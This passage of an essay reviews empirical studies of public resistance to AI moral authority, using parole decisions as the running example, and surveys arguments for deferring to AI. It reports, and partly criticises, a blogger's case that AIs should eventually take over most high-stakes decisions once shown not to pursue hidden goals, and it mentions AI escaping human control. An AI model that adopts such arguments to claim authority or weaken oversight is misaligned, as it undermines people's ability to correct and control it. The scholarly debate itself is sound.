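People also object to how machines decide. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, argue that people expect algorithms to maximize, which means picking a measurable outcome and doing whatever the data suggest will increase it most. A parole system that maximized public safety would release the prisoners least likely to reoffend, and would ignore remorse and promises unless they improved the forecast. Maximization resembles consequentialism, the moral theory that only results matter, which many people reject when it conflicts with rules against lying or doing harm.

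Dietvorst and Bartels first asked 707 people about seven decisions that a health insurance company makes, from choosing who receives advertisements to deciding whether to pay for a prescribed medicine. For all seven, people thought an algorithm was more likely than a human employee to maximize, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

They then asked another 706 people how likely they would be to switch insurers if theirs gave one of these decisions to an algorithm. People were least likely to switch over advertisements (1.81 out of 5) and most likely to switch over prescriptions (3.38). They were more likely to switch over decisions that engaged people's sense of right and wrong more strongly, and over decisions for which people found maximization less acceptable. Both correlations were nearly perfect, though they were calculated across only seven decisions. Bigman and Gray hadn't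 compared moral decisions with other kinds, and they acknowledged that people might dislike machines making any decisions at all.

The same pattern appeared when Dietvorst and Bartels told people that the algorithm and the human would perform equally well. Participants considered several choices between two groups of people, including which to rescue from a flood and which to send a flyer. The more a choice seemed to them a moral one, the more they preferred a human to make it. This held even after Dietvorst and Bartels controlled for how important the choice was, so caution about high stakes doesn't fully explain the preference.

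The last experiment is the most relevant to whether there is a taboo. The 1,605 participants read that their insurer was changing who decided which medicines to cover. The new decision maker was either a human or an algorithm, and in half of the cases the company would train it to maximize "specific concrete measures of outcomes". Participants again said how likely they would be to switch insurers, from 1 to 5:

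| New decision maker | No special training | Trained to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training a human to maximize made people much more inclined to leave. Training an algorithm to do so made less difference, presumably because people already assumed that algorithms maximize. This is evidence against a taboo on machines as such, which would give nobody a reason to object to a human employee. If people object to the method in humans as well as in machines, at least part of their objection is to the method.

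When the decision makers were trained to maximize, people still objected more to the algorithm than to the human, but the gap was 0.42, about half the gap between the untrained ones (0.81). Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people expect a human to keep noticing moral rules regardless of training. That is plausible and would make the remaining gap another objection to how machines decide, but they didn't test it. The gap could also come from a feeling that the decision belongs to humans.

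The experiment also doesn't rule out other kinds of taboo. A company that weighs the cost of a medicine against a patient's health is making a taboo trade-off. Perhaps people feel that it is wrong for anyone to reduce such a choice to a calculation, and object to algorithms because algorithms calculate. That taboo would apply to an accountant as much as to a computer. The objection may also have a more ordinary explanation, since the company never said which outcomes it would maximize, and customers of a health insurer might reasonably have suspected that profit was one of them.

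### The same advice from a human and an AI

If people dislike machines because they expect them to maximize good outcomes, they should like an AI that defends moral rules. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom that help test this. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being. In the first study, participants read dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find and kill everyone in hiding, and then read advice from either a human expert or an AI. Some advisors recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and others rejected it because killing is wrong. The human and the AI gave identical justifications.

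People trusted the AI less than the human, were less willing to rely on it in future, and placed more blame on anyone who followed its advice. The gap in trust remained after Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice. An AI at this level of authority only recommends, so the distrust can't be entirely about handing over the decision.

People did expect AI to be utilitarian. In the second study, utilitarian advice surprised participants less when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. In the last study, participants saw four unnamed advisors and guessed which was most likely to be an AI. Nearly half (48.5 percent) picked the one that recommended killing one person to save others in every version of the dilemma. They most often picked the advisor that always refused to recommend this as the human.

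So far this supports Dietvorst and Bartels. But an AI that rejected the sacrifice on principle still earned less trust than a human who did so in the same words, so the expectation that machines will maximize can't fully explain the distrust. In the second study, once Myers and Everett had controlled for agreement, people who read about killing one person to save others penalized humans more heavily than AIs for recommending it. That is understandable if they expect nothing better from a machine, but then the general distrust of AI must have some other source.

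One likely source is doubt about what the AI will recommend next. The more people agreed with a human's advice, the more they expected to agree with that human about other problems. Agreeing with an AI's advice raised this expectation less. People seem to have seen the AI's good advice as partly luck. A parole board member could likewise accept that a system judged one prisoner correctly but doubt that it understood why. This is an ordinary worry about reliability, and it could also explain why a single good outcome didn't satisfy people in Bigman and Gray's studies.

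### Whether a smarter machine seems a better one

If people object to machines because of what they lack, the objection should weaken as machines acquire it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) asked whether people expect morality to come with intelligence. Philosophers who defend the orthogonality thesis say there is no reason it should, because a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. For example, a very capable parole system might understand perfectly what people think is fair and have no tendency to act on it.

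Across nine studies with 3,895 people, Myers and Everett found that most people don't reason like this. In one later study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, then learned that a breakthrough had made it or him much more intelligent. Although Myers and Everett defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals whatever they are, people expected OmegaAI to understand moral norms better after the breakthrough and to care more about helping others, avoiding harm and being fair. The breakthrough raised their expectations of how much OmegaAI would care by 1.07 standard deviations, about twice the increase for Tom (0.56).

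This fits the idea that people see machines as morally deficient in a way that progress could repair. If the resistance came from a taboo, there would be no reason to expect it to fade as machines improve. However, Myers and Everett asked about morality, trust and danger, not authority. People could think better of a more intelligent machine and still not want it to make parole decisions. In an earlier study, making the AI more intelligent raised people's trust in it but didn't reduce the danger they saw in it, perhaps because a more capable machine can also do more damage. Better technology might therefore address the complaint that machines don't care while making people more afraid of what machines could do.

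### A job for which a machine seems better suited

Lacking a human mind could be an advantage in some jobs because a machine doesn't, for example, want a bonus. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguished making moral decisions from moral compliance, which means checking that others follow existing moral rules. In their first study, participants read about an athletic shoe company that wanted its factories to meet ethical standards. Either an AI or a company executive checked the factories, after receiving the same ethical training. People were somewhat more willing to buy the shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7). The researchers found similar preferences among Australian students when the companies sold milk or T-shirts.

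The preference was larger in a 299-participant study of a bank (5.24 against 4.21). Part of that score came from questions about how appropriate the checker's role was, which Nyilasy and colleagues adapted from Bigman and Gray. Much the same questions had earlier shown an aversion to machines, but here they showed a preference for one. This seems to be because people suspected the executive of ulterior motives (4.36 out of 7) more than they suspected the AI (3.02), and these suspicions statistically accounted for part of the preference.

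If people felt that machines must stay out of moral matters altogether, they should have disliked this arrangement. In the study of milk and T-shirts, the checker even had some power, because the company would halt its operations whenever the checker flagged a problem. But the AI was compared with an unappealing alternative, because Nyilasy and colleagues deliberately chose situations with a conflict of interest and told participants that executives' pay depended on profits. People might not prefer an AI to an independent inspector.

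A narrower taboo could also be consistent with these results. Someone might believe that only humans may decide what is right, but be happy for a machine to enforce their decisions. In parole cases, that person could accept an AI that checked whether the board had followed its own rules and given every prisoner the hearing the law requires, and object only if the AI decided who deserved release.

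### The people behind the machine

An AI's decisions depend on choices that people made when they built it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether reminding people of this changes their judgments. They gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting the train onto a side track would kill one miner instead of four. Each participant judged one of four things: a repairman diverting the train, a repair robot diverting it, theוrobot diverting it when participants were told that the company's engineers had programmed it, or the engineers' decision to program it that way.

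The same share of people, 71.1 percent, thought it permissible for the repairman and for the robot to divert the train. When the story mentioned the engineers, the figure fell to 61.8 percent for the robot and 62.9 percent for the engineers. The drop was modest, and the comparisons with the engineers were of borderline statistical significance. But the direction of the change fits poorly with the taboo view, because people were stricter when told about the humans behind the machine, and judged an apparently independent robot the same way as a man.

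Chen and Xie offer two possible reasons for the drop. The first is that programming turns a tragic exception into a policy. A repairman who diverts a train makes one terrible choice, while engineers who program a robot to do it decide in advance that it will sacrifice one person for four every time. An AI that decides parole would also apply a policy, so people could object to it without feeling that machines are forbidden to judge. The second reason is that people think nobody should give a machine such a task, which is much closer to a taboo.

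Participants' own explanations suggest that a minority thought robots aren't moral agents and shouldn't make life-or-death decisions. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the explanations by theme, and this theme appeared in 7.6 percent of them when the story mentioned only the robot and 12.4 percent when the story added that engineers had programmed it. In every version, most people talked about the number of lives saved.

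The equal figures for the repairman and the robot do not necessarily contradict Bigman and Gray, who asked whether a machine should decide, whereas Chen and Xie asked whether a robot already at the switch was permitted to divert the train. A person could think both that the robot did the right thing and that nobody should have put it there.

### Whether impurity is a kind of harm

The most ambitious argument against the taboo view is that people condemn acts only for the harm they see in them. Kurt Gray, Bigman's co-author, has defended this position with several colleagues, who call it dyadic morality. According to the theory, people judge an act by comparing it with a template in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the more wrong the act seems. The judgment depends on the harm people perceive, even if an outsider would not recognize it as harm.

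Sacrilege and sexual taboos look like exceptions, since people condemn some acts as impure or degrading even if they hurt nobody. *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (Gray, Schein and Ward, 2014) argues that these acts seem harmless only to the researchers who invent the examples. In its experiments, people who thought an apparently victimless act was wrong tended to see a victim automatically, without searching for an excuse. Someone who condemns burning a holy book may perceive harm to believers, to children who watch, or to the soul of the person who burns it.

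Applied to AI, the theory would explain the resistance without a taboo. A person who says that a machine must never decide parole, whatever the benefits, would be picturing a victim, perhaps a prisoner pleading with a machine that can't hear him. The practical complaints that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues heard from moralizers would then be sincere. Gray and Schein's dismissal of absolutism about genetically modified food would also apply to AI.

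Other psychologists have found condemnation that perceived harm doesn't seem to explain. In *Tainting the soul*, Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) asked American adults to read obituaries of people who had died by suicide or homicide. Perceived harm predicted how wrong participants thought the homicides were, but not the suicides, even though the questions covered harm to the dead person, to others and to God. Participants condemned suicide more if they believed it tainted the soul, felt more disgust at the obituaries or cared more about purity in general. They mostly thought that harm was their reason, so their explanations were a poor guide to what drove their judgments.

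Gray replied in the same year that harm did predict judgments of suicide, and Rottman, Kelemen and Young answered that purity mattered more. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as harm. If tainting a soul counts as harming it, Gray's theory can explain the finding, but it could explain almost any finding in this way, and it is hard to say what would count against it. If harm means that someone suffers or loses something, the theory is easier to test, and the study of suicide is a serious problem for it.

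The question is still unsettled for AI authority, but Chen and Xie found some suggestive evidence. They asked participants how much various moral considerations matter when judging the behavior of people and of an AI. Participants rated purity as more important for AI than for humans, by between 1.33 and 1.85 points on a five-point scale. Those who cared more about purity were also less willing to have the train diverted, even after Chen and Xie controlled for how much they cared about suffering. These analyses were exploratory, and valuing purity is different from seeing a particular decision as impure. It is also unclear what people mean by purity in an AI, since they may only want it to behave decently and be free of corruption. A proper test would ask people how harmful and how impure it seems for an AI to decide parole, and check whether perceived impurity still predicted condemnation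 among people who perceived the same amount of harm.

Even if Gray is right that these objections are about harm, the people who raise them might be no easier to persuade than people with a taboo. He and his colleagues hold that people see victims automatically, so they might still see a victim, and go on refusing the machine, after being shown that an automated parole system hurts fewer prisoners than the parole board does.

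## Evidence that separates the two explanations

Both explanations predict that most people will prefer a human parole board to a machine that decides equally well, so finding that preference again would not show which is correct. Their predictions differ on what happens when the machine improves, when refusing it has worse consequences, or when the person judging it is religious.

| | If the resistance is a taboo | If it is an ordinary objection |
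|---|---|---|
| The AI gets better | Opposition stays the same | Opposition falls, if the improvement fixes what people complained about |
| Refusing the AI costs more | Opposition stays the same, unless people come to see the choice as tragic | Opposition falls as the cost rises |
| The person is religious | More opposition if the taboo is literally about sacrilege, but not if it is secular | No difference, unless religion affects what people think machines lack |

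The predictions are less clear-cut than they look in the table. A parole system could predict reoffending perfectly and still feel nothing, so someone who objects because machines can't feel would have no reason to change her mind. People also sometimes relax a taboo, as Tetlock found. The evidence is therefore stronger when people change their minds than when they don't. People who drop their opposition when they imagine a better machine probably had no taboo against it, while those who still object may have a taboo or may be bothered by something the improvement didn't address.

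### When the AI gets better

The largest test covers nearly the whole labour market. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants judged each occupation assigned to them twice, first with AI as it was and then imagining an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than humans. The public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with AI as it was, and 58 percent with the better and cheaper AI.

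Another 12 percent of occupations, about 113 including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off-limits however good the AI was. Friis and Riley attribute this to moral repugnance, which they measured with a new scale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the scale captures the feeling that using AI for something is inherently wrong whatever the benefits, and draws on concerns about dignity, betrayal and absolute prohibitions.

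That leaves about 30 percent of occupations that the public would not automate even with the better AI, but that Friis and Riley don't count as off-limits. Some of these may be in what they call "moral friction zones", where AI could do the work but people reject it anyway, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. People may also have worried about job losses, or doubted that AI would ever be that good.

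The jump from 30 to 58 percent is good evidence that much of the resistance to automation isn't a taboo. The 12 percent is harder to interpret, because caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership are jobs in which people want someone to care about them, and Bigman and Gray's account of what machines lack would also predict resistance there. It is also unclear what it would mean for an AI to outperform a priest. If part of what a grieving family wants is the company of another person, no AI could do the job better, and they could refuse one without a taboo. The repugnance scale doesn't resolve this, because people who say that something is wrong whatever the benefits will naturally go on refusing it when the benefits grow, and their answers don't explain why they refuse.

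The survey's design may also have exaggerated the shift, because participants could see exactly what had changed between their two ratings and some may have felt they ought to respond to it. But it may have inflated the share of jobs that stayed off-limits too, because the imagined AI was cheaper as well as better, and saving money turns a hard choice into a taboo trade-off. A parent who would accept a better childminder might recoil from a cheaper one. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, ten from each participant, but only about 25 participants rated each occupation, so the results for single occupations are less certain than the totals.

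The main limitation of this evidence on AI authority is that it concerns occupations rather than decisions. Replacing a file clerk with software gives the software very little authority, so people who are happy to automate most jobs may still not want a machine to decide who leaves prison.

### Weighing unnaturalness against risk

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying legal authority, using another version of the survey of 100 AI applications. Each of their 589 American participants saw 12 applications. For each one, participants ticked any of five descriptions that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

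These five qualities predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in the applications' average acceptability, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 percent. So people weigh risks and benefits, but they also care about other things. An earlier German study by Brauner and colleagues found that risk and benefit explained nearly all the differences in how people valued 71 AI scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they asked whether human decisions to use AI were acceptable, whereas the German researchers mostly asked about what AI might do.

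Unnaturalness, the quality closest to taboo, mattered a lot. Among 40 things an organization might do with AI, a use that everyone called unnatural would score 2.62 points lower than one that nobody called unnatural, other things being equal. The equivalent drops were 2.27 points for dishonesty, 1.64 for risk and 0.99 for reduced accountability. Benefit made no statistically clear difference. For personal uses, benefit mattered most, though unnaturalness still mattered.

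One of the 100 applications closely resembles a parole system with the final say: an AI that determines criminal sentences without human review. It was among the least acceptable, with an average of 1.85. Multiplying the share of people who ticked each quality by that quality's weight gives a rough breakdown of why:

| Quality | Share who ticked it | Effect on acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 91% | −1.49 |
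| Unnatural | 50% | −1.31 |
| Dishonest | 39% | −0.89 |
| Reduces accountability | 62% | −0.61 |
| Benefits someone | 20% | +0.21 |

The model predicts a score of 5.92 for a use with none of these qualities and about 1.83 for AI sentencing, almost exactly what participants gave it. Risk lowered the score most, but unnaturalness lowered it almost as much, even though far fewer people ticked it. The predicted score would rise only to about 3.3 if nobody had thought AI sentencing was risky, and to about 3.1 if nobody had thought it unnatural, both below the neutral point of 4. On these figures, neither explanation can account for the whole objection, and ordinary complaints make up more of it than unnaturalness does.

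The breakdown is approximate because the weights come from comparing applications, and changing people's minds about one application might work differently. People who dislike an application may also tick every bad quality on the list. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the views of people who accepted an application and people who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted 46.6 percent of the variation, about half as much as before.

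People may also use "unnatural" partly to mean "pointless", since they were much less likely to see a benefit in the applications they called unnatural (a correlation of −0.62). People with more experience of an application tended to find it less unnatural and more acceptable. That could be because the strangeness wears off, or because people avoid whatever they find unnatural. But experience and acceptance were also linked for organizations' uses of AI, which people often don't choose for themselves, so avoidance probably doesn't fully explain the link.

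Comparing individual applications also counts against a general taboo on machines with legal power. An AI judge in small claims and civil disputes scored 2.64, noticeably better than AI sentencing, although half of participants called each one unnatural. The main differences were that fewer people thought the AI judge was risky (68 percent against 91) or dishonest (25 against 39). An AI that automatically issued traffic tickets and minor penalties scored 3.70, which is only slightly unacceptable. If people felt that no machine may punish a human, they should have objected strongly to the fines too.

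One item describes deference almost exactly: following an AI's advice even when its reasoning is too complex for any human to understand. Its mean score was 3.06. Seventy-seven percent of participants called it risky, but only 27 percent called it unnatural. Most people seem to see this kind of deference as too risky rather than as a moral violation.

### Whether people mean "no matter how great the benefits"

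Answers that disregard consequences are central to the case for a taboo, so it matters whether people mean them. Baron and Leshner tested this by asking 49 people to imagine they were US officials deciding whether to approve a genetically modified wheat. The wheat's benefits ranged from cheaper grain and higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from a rare stomach ache to the extinction of several wild species.

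People were less likely to take an absolute position when refusing meant giving up a greater benefit. They took such a position, for example accepting the wheat only if it did no harm at all, in 30 percent of cases when the benefit was cheaper American wheat and in 19 percent when it was less child malnutrition. In only 4 percent of cases, people said the wheat would be unacceptable even if it did no harm, which is the answer someone with a strict taboo would give.

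The odds also affected people who had taken an absolute position. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, they approved the wheat 43 percent of the time. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it about 8 percent of the time. People without an absolute position approved it more often, but their approval also fell as the odds worsened, from 86 to 34 percent.

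People came up with 33 exceptions when Baron and Leshner challenged their absolute values. In 16 of those cases, they then repeated that no benefit could be great enough. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, but it makes more sense if "no matter how great the benefits" is a way of saying "I feel very strongly about this". Baron and Leshner describe such values as "strong opinions, weakly held".

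In 11 of the 16 cases, however, the exception people had thought of traded like for like, such as sacrificing some lives to save more. Under Tetlock's theory, such a choice is tragic rather than taboo, so these people could have held a sacred value all along. To find out whether people have a taboo, researchers therefore need to ask what kind of benefit would change their minds, as well as whether any would.

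#### Whether people accept the premise

People answering the question about modified food have to suppose that the risks are tiny. Someone who is convinced that the food is poisonous may be unable to suppose this, and so answer about the food as she believes it to be. Similarly, most people would say no when asked whether a drunk pilot should fly a plane if doing so were perfectly safe, because they can't take the supposition seriously.

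Royzman and colleagues argue that this is what happens with modified food. In the five studies of *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, they found that most apparent absolutists misunderstood the question, couldn't give a valid answer, or both. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't validly answer it, absolutism fell to nearly zero. Most opponents were willing to welcome the food in a world where it was safe and useful, once the researchers helped them imagine one.

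A defender of the taboo view could object that screening out everyone who won't accept the premise might remove the people the test was meant to detect, because refusing to entertain a proposal is one mark of a taboo. This might explain the fall to nearly zero. It doesn't explain why most opponents changed their minds once they had help imagining safe food, since people with a taboo should have found it wrong even then.

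Other evidence suggests that absolutist answers aren't just confusion. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) surveyed 636 people representative of the German population. They asked supporters of the technology a mirror image of the usual questions, such as whether the law should allow it however great the risks and however small the benefits. If the wording had just confused people, both sides should have given absolute answers about equally often, but opponents gave significantly more. Opponents were also more willing to donate towards preventing approval of the technology than supporters were to donate towards promoting it.

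In Inbar, Scott and Rozin's survey of three countries, 81 percent of American opponents gave the consequence-insensitive answer. Across the three countries, people who gave it were less willing than other opponents to eat modified food and more willing to campaign against it. These results show that absolutists feel strongly, which is compatible with Royzman and colleagues' claim that they are worried about consequences. A parent who believed that a food would harm her child would also refuse to buy it and might well join a campaign.

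#### Fear of the unknown

The worry may also be vaguer than a belief about any particular harm. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, asked 130 students how they would react to unpleasant things such as stepping in dog mess or shaking a stranger's sweaty hand. Because people use the word "disgusting" loosely, they also asked about specific reactions, such as gagging, feeling creeped out and wanting to run away. Weeks later, in a seemingly unrelated survey, the same students said whether they wanted restrictions on modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research however great the benefits.

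Students who were easily creeped out were more likely to want absolute restrictions. A tendency to feel nauseated did not independently predict this. In a follow-up survey, students took "creeped out" to mean uneasy about a possible threat, rather than disgusted or certain of danger. Someone who feels this way will find it hard to believe assurances that the risks are small, because she doesn't know what the risks are. This would lead her to want an absolute restriction without any sense of sacrilege. Her objection isn't quite an ordinary one either, since she hasn't worked out what she is objecting to. The study is small and its participants all attended one American university, but the idea seems worth testing on AI, because AI is unfamiliar and few people understand it.

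#### What this means for the AI surveys

The consequence-insensitive answers in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* have the same weakness. Before counting them as evidence of a taboo, researchers would need to check that people understood the question and could suppose, while answering it, that the AI worked. The moralizers mostly gave practical reasons, so there is a good chance that many of them couldn't suppose this. Their lower use of AI in the grading task, like the German donations, shows how strongly they objected, but not why.

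Friis and Riley's survey asked people to imagine that AI had improved, much as Royzman and colleagues had done with food technology. Many people changed their minds in both cases, but 12 percent of occupations stayed off-limits to AI, whereas absolutism about food almost vanished. However, Royzman and colleagues took care to make sure that people had accepted the premise, and someone who refuses an AI childminder may still be imagining an unsafe one.

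### Religious people

If people resisted AI authority because they saw it as sacrilege in the strict sense, resistance should be strongest among religious people and in religious matters. The evidence on religious matters is mixed. Friis and Riley found that clergy are among the off-limits occupations. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, 73 percent of participants called relying on AI for spiritual guidance unnatural, and only 33 percent called it risky. Few of the applications had such a large gap, so this is about as close as the survey comes to a purely moral objection. Yet participants found spiritual guidance from an AI more acceptable (3.03) than an AI judge (2.64) and much more acceptable than AI sentencing (1.85). This could be because people who consult an AI about God affect mainly themselves.

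Religious people don't seem to be more resistant either. Zheng, Young and DeSteno found in 2026 that more religious people granted chatbots more moral authority, the opposite of what we would expect if they saw AI authority as sacrilege. Karataş and Cutright reported in 2023 that people were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations after being reminded of God. They suggest that thinking about God makes people feel small and aware that humans are fallible, which makes human advice seem less special. Psychologists have often had trouble reproducing the effects of such reminders, so this finding should be treated with caution, but it is consistent with the 2026 result.

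This is a problem for the idea that AI usurps God's place. People who already accept guidance from a source other than human judgment may find it easier to accept guidance from a machine. The findings are less of a problem for the idea of a secular taboo. Someone who thinks only humans may judge humans could be an atheist, and might hold that view more firmly because she recognizes no higher judge. The findings also concern advice and moral authority in general. A believer could be happy to ask a chatbot for moral advice, where the AI only informs or recommends, and still be appalled to learn that it had decided her brother's parole.

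### What the public says about who should be in charge

In November 2026, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization, surveyed 1,344 US adults and found that 85 percent wanted AI to be subservient to humans (*People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare*, 2026). Eriksson and colleagues cite the same figure from the institute's 2023 survey. AI improved greatly in those three years, so if people wanted AI to be subservient only because it wasn't good enough to be in charge, the figure should have fallen.

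An ordinary explanation accounts for this as well as the taboo view does. A more capable AI could do more damage if it escaped human control, so people might want to keep it subservient even as they came to trust its answers. The Sentience Institute also found that Americans were significantly more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021.

Sixty-nine percent of Americans support banning the creation of sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, which doesn't fit well with the view that people object to what machines lack. If people kept machines out of moral decisions because machines can't feel, a machine that could feel should be more welcome. People may support a ban for other reasons, such as believing that the machine would be dangerous or that it would be wrong to make it suffer. But concern for its welfare doesn't seem to be growing, because the share who think sentient AIs would deserve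 respect fell from 75 percent in 2021 to 64 percent in 2026. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, people also found it fairly acceptable (5.24 out of 7) for an organization to shut down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to go on existing. Giving machines feelings might remove one objection to their authority without making people any more willing to give up control.

None of this shows how much authority people would allow. Someone who wants AI to be subservient could accept any of the four levels, even the last, since a legislature could give a parole system the final say in each case and still revoke that power at any time. Questions about particular uses are more informative. People were exactly neutral about using AI to predict and prevent crimes (4.00) but firmly against letting it set sentences without human review. Eriksson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which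 people viewed AI more favourably for refugee settlement and for getting welfare recipients into work than for parole decisions.

### The missing experiment

The gap between predicting crimes and setting sentences does not establish that people object to authority itself, because people also see the two uses differently in accountability, risk and benefit. Only 27 percent of Eriksson and colleagues' participants thought that predicting crimes with AI reduces accountability, against 62 percent for AI sentencing. More participants also thought that AI sentencing was risky, and fewer saw any benefit in it. People may object to a machine with the final say because it is a machine, or because nobody would answer for its mistakes.

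Preferences about AI at work don't separate these possibilities either. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) covers 844 occupational tasks and includes a scale for how much human involvement workers want in each. But workers who want to stay involved in their own jobs may be thinking of their pay or the parts of the work they enjoy. To learn whether authority itself is the problem, researchers would have to randomly assign the AI's level of authority and keep everything else as constant as they can.

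In a test based on the parole board, for example, each participant would read one version of a story in which an outside adviser to the board has one of the four levels of authority. The adviser would be an AI for half of the participants and a panel of human statisticians for the other half. Every version would state the same accuracy, allow the same right of appeal and name the same official as answerable for mistakes. The human panel is essential because people might dislike any outsider having the final say over a prisoner.

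If people have a taboo on AI authority, their opposition should jump when the AI moves from recommending to deciding, but not when the panel does. If they object to any outsider taking over the board's job, opposition to the AI and the panel should rise together. If they object to AI in general, they should already oppose the AI much more than the panel when both only inform the board, and the gap should stay about the same as their authority grows.

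Accountability would be the hardest factor to hold constant, because an official who can reverse a decision seems more responsible for it than one who can't, whatever the story says. The researchers would have to ask participants whom they would blame for a mistake, and compare people who gave the same answer. They would also need to take Royzman and colleagues' precautions, and check that participants believed the accuracy figure and could imagine the system working as described. Some participants might pass these checks, blame the same official whether the AI or the panel decided, and still accept the panel but not the AI. They would be much better candidates for having a taboo on AI authority than anyone identified in the existing surveys.

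## The view that the feeling should be discounted

Suppose an experiment found people who would accept the panel of statisticians but never the AI. Some argue that legislators should ignore this aversion when deciding how much authority an AI may have, because humans decide badly, AI could decide much better, and the aversion is irrelevant to what is right. These claims need separate arguments, because an AI could be a poor decision maker even if the aversion were irrelevant.

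### The case for deference

Cosmos Institute sets out four arguments for deferring to AI, each of which starts from a human weakness. It rejects all four because it thinks making one's own choices is part of living well.

People neglect scale. They care more about one victim they can picture than about thousands they can't, and more about the present than the distant future. A parole board meets the prisoner but not the strangers he might harm if released. An AI could weigh everyone's interests equally. In the most ambitious version of the argument, trillions of people may live in the future, and their welfare matters far more than any living person's wish to make their own choices.

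People are also morally confused, because they apply intuitions that evolved in small tribes to complex technological societies. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like. If an AI could handle that uncertainty better than we can, refusing to defer to it would be negligent.

The third weakness is coordination. Dealing with climate change and pandemics requires many people to act together, and individuals choosing freely often don't. Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a sovereign to keep order among them, and a defender of deference to AI could propose software for that job.

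Finally, people fail by their own standards. They eat and drink too much and fall in love with the wrong people. If an AI's choices left them more satisfied, it would be odd for them to insist on choosing for themselves.

These arguments support different levels of authority. Someone who drinks too much might need only a recommendation, which she can ignore. A coordination problem is harder to solve if people can ignore the solution, so that argument favors giving an AI the final decision. All four arguments describe what humans do badly, which doesn't establish that any actual AI does better.

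In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) compares AIs directly with humans and concludes that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, because developers can try to make AIs good, whereas humans evolved through a process that had no such goal. AIs could also become far more intelligent than people and make decisions quickly enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

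Bentham's Bulldog compares keeping humans in control, with AI as an adviser, to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. People would also be likely to reject the advice they most needed, because their worst errors may be the ones they are unwilling to correct. Few people who conclude that eating meat is wrong stop eating it, and humanity would probably ignore an AI that told it to take the suffering of wild animals seriously.

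Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future without such guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise future. On these guesses, a future without a handover to AI would probably lose more than 99 percent of the value it could have had.

Under the proposal, people should hand over most decisions only once they have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals. The AIs should also be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in their preferences and intelligent enough for the job, and should have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models are too inconsistent to meet this standard, so many people who object to AI authority today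 could accept the whole argument. Those who would disagree most are people who would still refuse once an AI had met every condition.

The chess comparison is imperfect because everyone agrees who has won a game of chess. A state can check whether a parole system predicts reoffending, but no result could show how much a prisoner's remorse should count. Bentham's Bulldog admits that ethics seems harder to verify than many other subjects, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs do better philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about the questions the AIs would have to settle, such as whether adding more happy people makes the world better. They might recognize a good argument without being able to tell whether its conclusion was true.

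*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* offers a version that depends less on solving ethics. It proposes that AI could help organizations meet standards no human institution meets, such as avoiding corruption with 99.99 percent reliability. Most people agree that corruption is bad, so this is a more promising place to start, as long as corrupt officials can't rig the system and then hide behind it.

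### Instincts from another age

A good case for deference would still have to explain the feeling against it. If many people feel that a machine must not decide who leaves prison, that may be some evidence that it shouldn't. Debunking arguments are meant to remove this kind of evidence by showing that the cause of a belief has no connection with its truth. For example, if a parole board member realizes that a prisoner strikes her as dangerous only because he looks like a film villain, she should stop relying on that impression.

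The best-known debunking arguments in ethics appeal to evolution. Applied to AI, such an argument would go like this:

1. The feeling that a machine must not decide comes from instincts that developed long before anyone built such machines.
2. Instincts that developed in one set of circumstances are unreliable in very different ones.
3. So the feeling is an unreliable guide to what AI should decide.

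The second premise draws heavily on the work of the psychologist Joshua Greene. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compared the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Gut reactions are the automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning is the manual mode, which is slower but more adaptable. In a 2014 article with the same title, he argued that we should trust reasoning over gut reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of it.

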